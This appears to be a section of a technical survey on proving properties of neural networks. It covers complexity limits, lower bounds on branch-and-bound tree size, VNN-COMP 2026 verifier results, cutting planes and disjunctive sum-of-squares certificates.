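If every true property had a certificate whose length and checking time grew only polynomially with the size of the query, then every formula without a solution would have a short proof that it has none, and NP would equal coNP, as Isac and colleagues point out. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP equals coNP, but nobody has disproved it. The argument applies to any certificate format, including trees and algebraic identities. It also applies to the short universal formulas of Kim and colleagues, because checking their identities can be as hard as the original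 query.

Until October 2026, a more precise argument relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0, even when the number of clauses is proportional to n. Together with the encoding above, the hypothesis ruled out any verifier whose worst-case time grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of neurons. AI models have now refuted it. OpenAI released one refutation and Anthropic another, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, so lower bounds for verification that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported.

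The NP-completeness results still hold, since a running time such as 2^√n grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 but faster than any polynomial. The new algorithms also do not automatically give fast verifiers. Translating a network into clauses requires variables for the arithmetic on every weight, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons but about 13,000 weights. A running time that is subexponential in the number of clause variables may therefore still exceed 2^300.

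### Trees that have to be large

Splitting on neurons gives at most 2^k leaves for k unstable neurons, and for some networks the number of leaves must grow almost that fast. The branch-and-bound section considered two identical neurons, a = a′ = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1]. Their difference d = a − a′ is always 0, but the triangle relaxation allows it to reach 1/2 at x = 0. Splitting on the first neuron lowers this upper bound to 0.

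Now put k such pairs side by side, each with its own input, and let Y = d1 + … + dk. The claim is Y ≤ c. If a leaf leaves m pairs unsplit, the triangles allow Y to reach m/2 there, whatever the splits on the other pairs. The leaf therefore closes only if m ≤ 2c, which takes at least k − 2c splits on every path from the root. The tree has at least

2^(k − 2c)

leaves. With 100 pairs and the claim Y ≤ 25, that is 2^50, or about 10^15, although the claim holds with a margin of 25.

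This tree is large partly because it may split only on neurons. Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2023), in *Lower bounds on the size of general branch-and-bound trees*, allow more flexible splits for integer programs. A split may take any combination of the variables with whole-number coefficients and separate the cases where its value is at most an integer b from those where it is at least b + 1. They construct packing, covering and travelling-salesman problems for which every such tree has exponential size. For another constructed problem, the exponential bound still holds when random noise is added to the coefficients.

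Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power and Limitations of Branch and Cut*, also allow cutting planes. They translate branch-and-cut proofs whose coefficients are not too large into proofs that use only cutting planes, so exponential lower bounds for cutting-plane proofs of certain formulas carry over to these branch-and-cut proofs.

Both results assume nothing about running times, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect them. But they concern constructed problems. On trained networks, the trees that Duong and colleagues checked typically had at most a few hundred leaves.

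### What verifiers can handle

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, together 94% of the instances. The table shows some of its results.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
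| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

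Verifiers handled the network with 138 million parameters without difficulty, but left more than a third of the instances unresolved for transformers about 1,800 times smaller. Part of this difference comes from how the instances were selected. The transformer benchmark excludes every instance that plain bound propagation could easily prove, and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks were filtered in a similar way.

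A benchmark of networks trained to be easy to verify also remains hard, with 22 of its 60 instances unsolved. That benchmark and the last four in the table account for 190 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left open. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly −1 or 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of those 45 instances, and the other nine are open.

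Four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, although one might have expected NP-completeness to make them hard. The instances have up to 100 variables, and random formulas of that size are also easy for modern SAT solvers.

### Why parameter count predicts so little

What makes a proof expensive is the number of unstable neurons. Consider a first-layer neuron with weights w_j, and let z0 be its pre-activation at the centre of a region in which every input can change by up to ε. The neuron is unstable exactly when

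|z0| < ε·Σ|w_j|.

The right-hand side of the formula grows with the size of the region. For 3,072 inputs with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 1/255, it is about 0.12. If only one pixel may change, it is about 0.00004, and almost no neurons are unstable. The VGG16 properties range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528 pixels, which helps explain how verifiers can handle such a large network.

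Training can affect both sides of the formula by shrinking the weights or moving pre-activations away from 0. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark of networks trained for verification, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Data and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved correct and robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
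| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the input regions four times as wide caused far fewer timeouts. Each network had been trained for its own ε, and training for a large ε probably keeps more neurons stable. It also lowered the network's accuracy by over 26 percentage points. Widening the network roughly doubled the timeouts at the two smaller values of ε and made no difference at the largest.

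The most direct evidence for the role of unstable neurons comes from ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, a neuron whose pre-activation z lies in [1, 2] is stable and outputs z. We can also write that output as

3/2 + ReLU(z − 3/2) − ReLU(3/2 − z),

which contains two unstable neurons. The triangles now allow 7/4 at z = 3/2, where the true value is 3/2. The network's behaviour and the property have not changed, but the proof has become harder.

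ReluSplitter's benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, and gives verifiers three times as much time on the rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN proved all 96 true properties, while SuperSimple, which propagates bounds but never splits, proved 28. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so not all of the difference comes from splitting. But on a malware benchmark with networks of up to 1.5 million parameters, SuperSimple proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, so a large network may not need splitting.

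### What has been proved with a checkable certificate

The competition counts answers rather than certificates, so we can't tell from these totals how many of the answers an outsider could check. The largest networks in Duong and colleagues' experiments had 1.7 million parameters, about one-eightieth as many as VGG16. Their checker confirmed properties of every network they tested, but it cannot yet handle the vision transformers or many of the image classifiers in the competition.

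Certificates are even further from covering language models. The SafeNLP benchmark concerns sentences, but the network it verifies is a classifier with 128 hidden neurons. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, which is reduced to 30 numbers before it reaches the classifier. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the reduced vectors of several rewordings. A proof covers every vector in the box, including many that no sentence produces. It does not cover rewordings whose vectors fall outside the box, or Sentence-BERT itself.

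*ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, September 2026) proposes a way to propagate sets of values through language models. As the title suggests, this is early work, and a certificate format for such models would be a further step.

### Stronger proofs at the leaves

A tree's total computation time is the number of leaves times the average time per leaf. If a stronger method takes r times as long per leaf, it saves time only if it reduces the number of leaves by more than a factor of r. In a balanced tree, that means removing more than log2(r) splits from every path. A method that is 1,000 times slower per leaf has to remove about ten splits per path.

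For the 100 pairs of identical neurons it easily does. For one pair,

1/4 − d = (1/2 − d)² + a(a′ − x) + a′(a − x) − a(a − x) − a′(a′ − x).

The first term is a square, the next two are products of nonnegative quantities, and the ReLU equations make the last two zero. So d ≤ 1/4, and adding 100 copies proves Y ≤ 25. This certificate has 100 squares and 200 products, and it replaces a tree that has 10^15 leaves.

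For the two-neuron network, by contrast, Putinar's form cannot prove y ≤ 1/2 at any degree, but one split leaves two cases, and a single linear inequality settles each. Algebra helps more when many neurons each contribute a little looseness, and splitting helps more when one neuron causes most of it.

Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023) combined splitting with semidefinite relaxation in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, and proved that splitting can close the gap the relaxation leaves. At level 1, a combined certificate would not have to store a Gram matrix for each leaf, because the multipliers determine it, but the checker would have to factor that matrix. With 1,000 neurons, factoring takes a few hundred million operations per leaf, and exact fractions make each operation slower.

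So far, the most successful tools have done little computation per leaf. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools in 2026, as in 2025, combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. Their developers look for improvements that add little computation per leaf. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added a step that removes parts of a case that are already known to contain no violation and tightens the ranges of hidden neurons. According to the team's description in the report by Kaulen and colleagues, this can more than halve both the problem size and the running time when verifying stability proofs for controllers.

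### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an inequality that the network always satisfies but the relaxation can violate. For the identical neurons, a ≤ a′ is a cut. A tree with two leaves proves it for one pair, so proving it for all 100 pairs takes 200 leaves. Adding up these cuts proves Y ≤ 0, which is stronger than the claim that needed 10^15 leaves without cuts.

GCP-CROWN, from *General cutting planes for bound-propagation-based neural network verification* (2022), adds cutting planes (cuts) to bound propagation. Each cut gets a nonnegative multiplier in the backward pass, just as each split does in β-CROWN. A cut may involve pre-activations, post-activations and the variables t, which are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The bound is valid as long as the cuts are. GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which does not normally report how it derived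 them.

BICCOS derives cuts from the verifier's own tree, as *Scalable neural network verification with branch-and-bound inferred cutting planes* (2024) describes. Suppose the verifier closes a leaf in which neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive. No violating input has this pattern, so every violating input satisfies

t1 + t2 + (1 − t3) ≤ 2.

For whole numbers, this inequality is equivalent to a clause that Picid might learn. It also excludes fractional points, such as t1 = t2 = 0.9 and t3 = 0.1, which tightens the relaxation in cases that are still open. If the proof at the leaf did not use neuron 3, the stronger cut t1 + t2 ≤ 1 also holds.

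A certificate that uses a cut has to include a reason for it. There are two main kinds:

- For a cut obtained by rounding, the certificate stores the weights of the inequalities that were added up. The checker repeats the sum and the rounding, as in a VIPR certificate.
- For a cut from a closed leaf, it stores the proof for that leaf. If the verifier dropped a neuron to strengthen the cut, the proof has to work for the larger case too.

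The certificate must also order the cuts so that none depends on itself, and record where each cut holds. A BICCOS cut assumes the negated property, so it may be false for inputs that satisfy the property, and it cannot simply be reused for another property. In return, the certificate proves each cut only once, however many leaves use it. The APTP format avoids these requirements because its checker solves each leaf again.

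### Several identities of low degree

Ahmadi, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Disjunctive Sum of Squares*, apply the same trade to polynomials. Instead of one identity of high degree, they divide space into regions and give an identity of low degree for each. For example, they write Motzkin's polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y², which is not a sum of squares, in two ways:

M = (1 − xy)² + (x²y − xy²)² + 2xy(1 − xy)²,
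M = (1 + xy)² + (x²y + xy²)² − 2xy(1 + xy)².

The first identity proves M ≥ 0 wherever xy ≥ 0, and the second wherever xy ≤ 0. Both have degree 6, like M. A single identity that multiplies M by x² + y² has degree 8, so a general Gram matrix needs 15 rows instead of 10.

Their main theorem covers forms, which are polynomials whose terms all have the same degree. For each number of variables n and even degree d, there is an explicit sequence of ever finer divisions of space. Each region is described by a single inequality q ≥ 0. For every form of degree d that is positive everywhere except at the origin, some division in the sequence allows the form to be written, for each region, as σ0 + σ1·q, where σ0 and σ1 are sums of squares and no term has degree above d.

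The regions are narrow cones around chosen directions. By continuity, a form that is positive in one direction stays positive nearby, and the proof turns this into an identity for each cone. If the directions are close enough together, the cones cover the whole space.

The drawback is the number of regions. The theorem guarantees that (1 + 2M)^n are enough, where M is now an integer that grows roughly like 1/μ as μ, the form's minimum on the unit sphere, shrinks. Halving a small μ can therefore multiply this bound by about 2^n. An exponential bound is expected, because proving a polynomial nonnegative is NP-hard. With one variable per neuron, an ACAS Xu network has n above 300, so the bound is of no practical use there. However, the regions are independent, so a solver can treat them in parallel, and no semidefinite program grows as the division gets finer. Another theorem extends the method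 to polynomials on bounded sets, which include the encoding of a ReLU network.

In practice, Ahmadi and colleagues split adaptively with branch and bound. They tested 14 polynomials with three to six variables for which the standard sum-of-squares test does not find the minimum. With one of two starting divisions, 12 needed at most eight regions, and the other two needed 69 and 98. Claude Code later improved the code, which reduced those two counts to 32 and 64.

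Another experiment compares stronger and weaker proofs at the leaves. The task is to minimize xᵀQx over nonnegative x whose entries add up to 1. Ahmadi and colleagues used semidefinite bounds and compared the resulting number of regions with published results for an older method based on linear programs.

| Problem | Variables | Regions, linear bounds | Regions, semidefinite bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
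| Q1 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Q2 | 12 | 158 | 42 |
| Q3 | 5 | 44 | 5 |
| Q4 | 5 | 27 | 17 |

The stronger bounds reduced the number of regions by a factor of 1.6 to 8.8. The comparison leaves out running times, so it does not show which method was faster. The two methods may also choose their splits differently. With the same semidefinite bounds, Ahmadi and colleagues also found the exact size of the largest clique in four random graphs with 75 vertices. Each problem has 75 variables and needed 4 to 48 regions.

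These semidefinite bounds are closely related to the doubly nonnegative relaxation of ReLU networks. Both certify a quadratic expression in nonnegative variables as a sum of squares plus products of the variables with nonnegative weights. For five or more variables, some expressions that are never negative have no such certificate. A classical example is the Horn form

H = (x1 − x2 + x3 − x4 + x5)² + 4·x1(x4 − x5) + 4·x2·x5.

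All its terms are visibly nonnegative if x4 ≥ x5. If x5 ≥ x4, we can rewrite it as

H = (x1 − x2 + x3 + x4 − x5)² + 4·x2·x4 + 4·x3(x5 − x4).

One split thus proves a case that the relaxation alone cannot. A single split might also be enough for networks on which the doubly nonnegative relaxation is not quite tight, but Ahmadi and colleagues did not test any neural networks.

Their theorem leaves out forms that are 0 somewhere other than the origin, which correspond to claims with no margin. Nobody knows whether every nonnegative form has a proof of this kind. A polynomial by Charles Delzell is an encouraging example. Multiplying it by a power of x1² + x2² + x3² + x4² never makes it a sum of squares, but two identities of its own degree are enough to prove it nonnegative.

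### The three kinds of certificate compared

In the table's last column, "verified" means that a program has reported a proved bound or property for the network. Far fewer networks have certificates that a separate checker has accepted.

| Certificate | What it stores | Cost to find | Cost to check | Largest network shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Multipliers for the final bound and for the range of each hidden neuron | A few passes through the network for each bound | Sums and sign checks | Verified: 1.5 million parameters (SuperSimple). Checked: small digit classifiers (TorchLean) |
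| Positivity | Multipliers and Gram matrices | A semidefinite program that grows steeply with the degree, or cheap special formulas at level 1 | Comparing coefficients and factoring matrices | Verified: 2.47 million parameters (SDP-CROWN). Checked as exact identities: small examples |
| Tree | The splits and, in some formats, a proof for each leaf, lemma and cut | Up to 2^k leaves for k unstable neurons | Arithmetic at each leaf, or a solver run if the leaf has no proof | Verified: 138 million parameters (α,β-CROWN, possibly without splits). Checked: 1.7 million (NeuralSAT with APTP) |
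| Tree with positivity certificates at the leaves | The splits, with multipliers and Gram matrices for each leaf | Fewer leaves, but a semidefinite program at each | Factoring matrices at each leaf | Disjunctive sums of squares: quadratic expressions with 75 variables, other polynomials with up to six, no networks |
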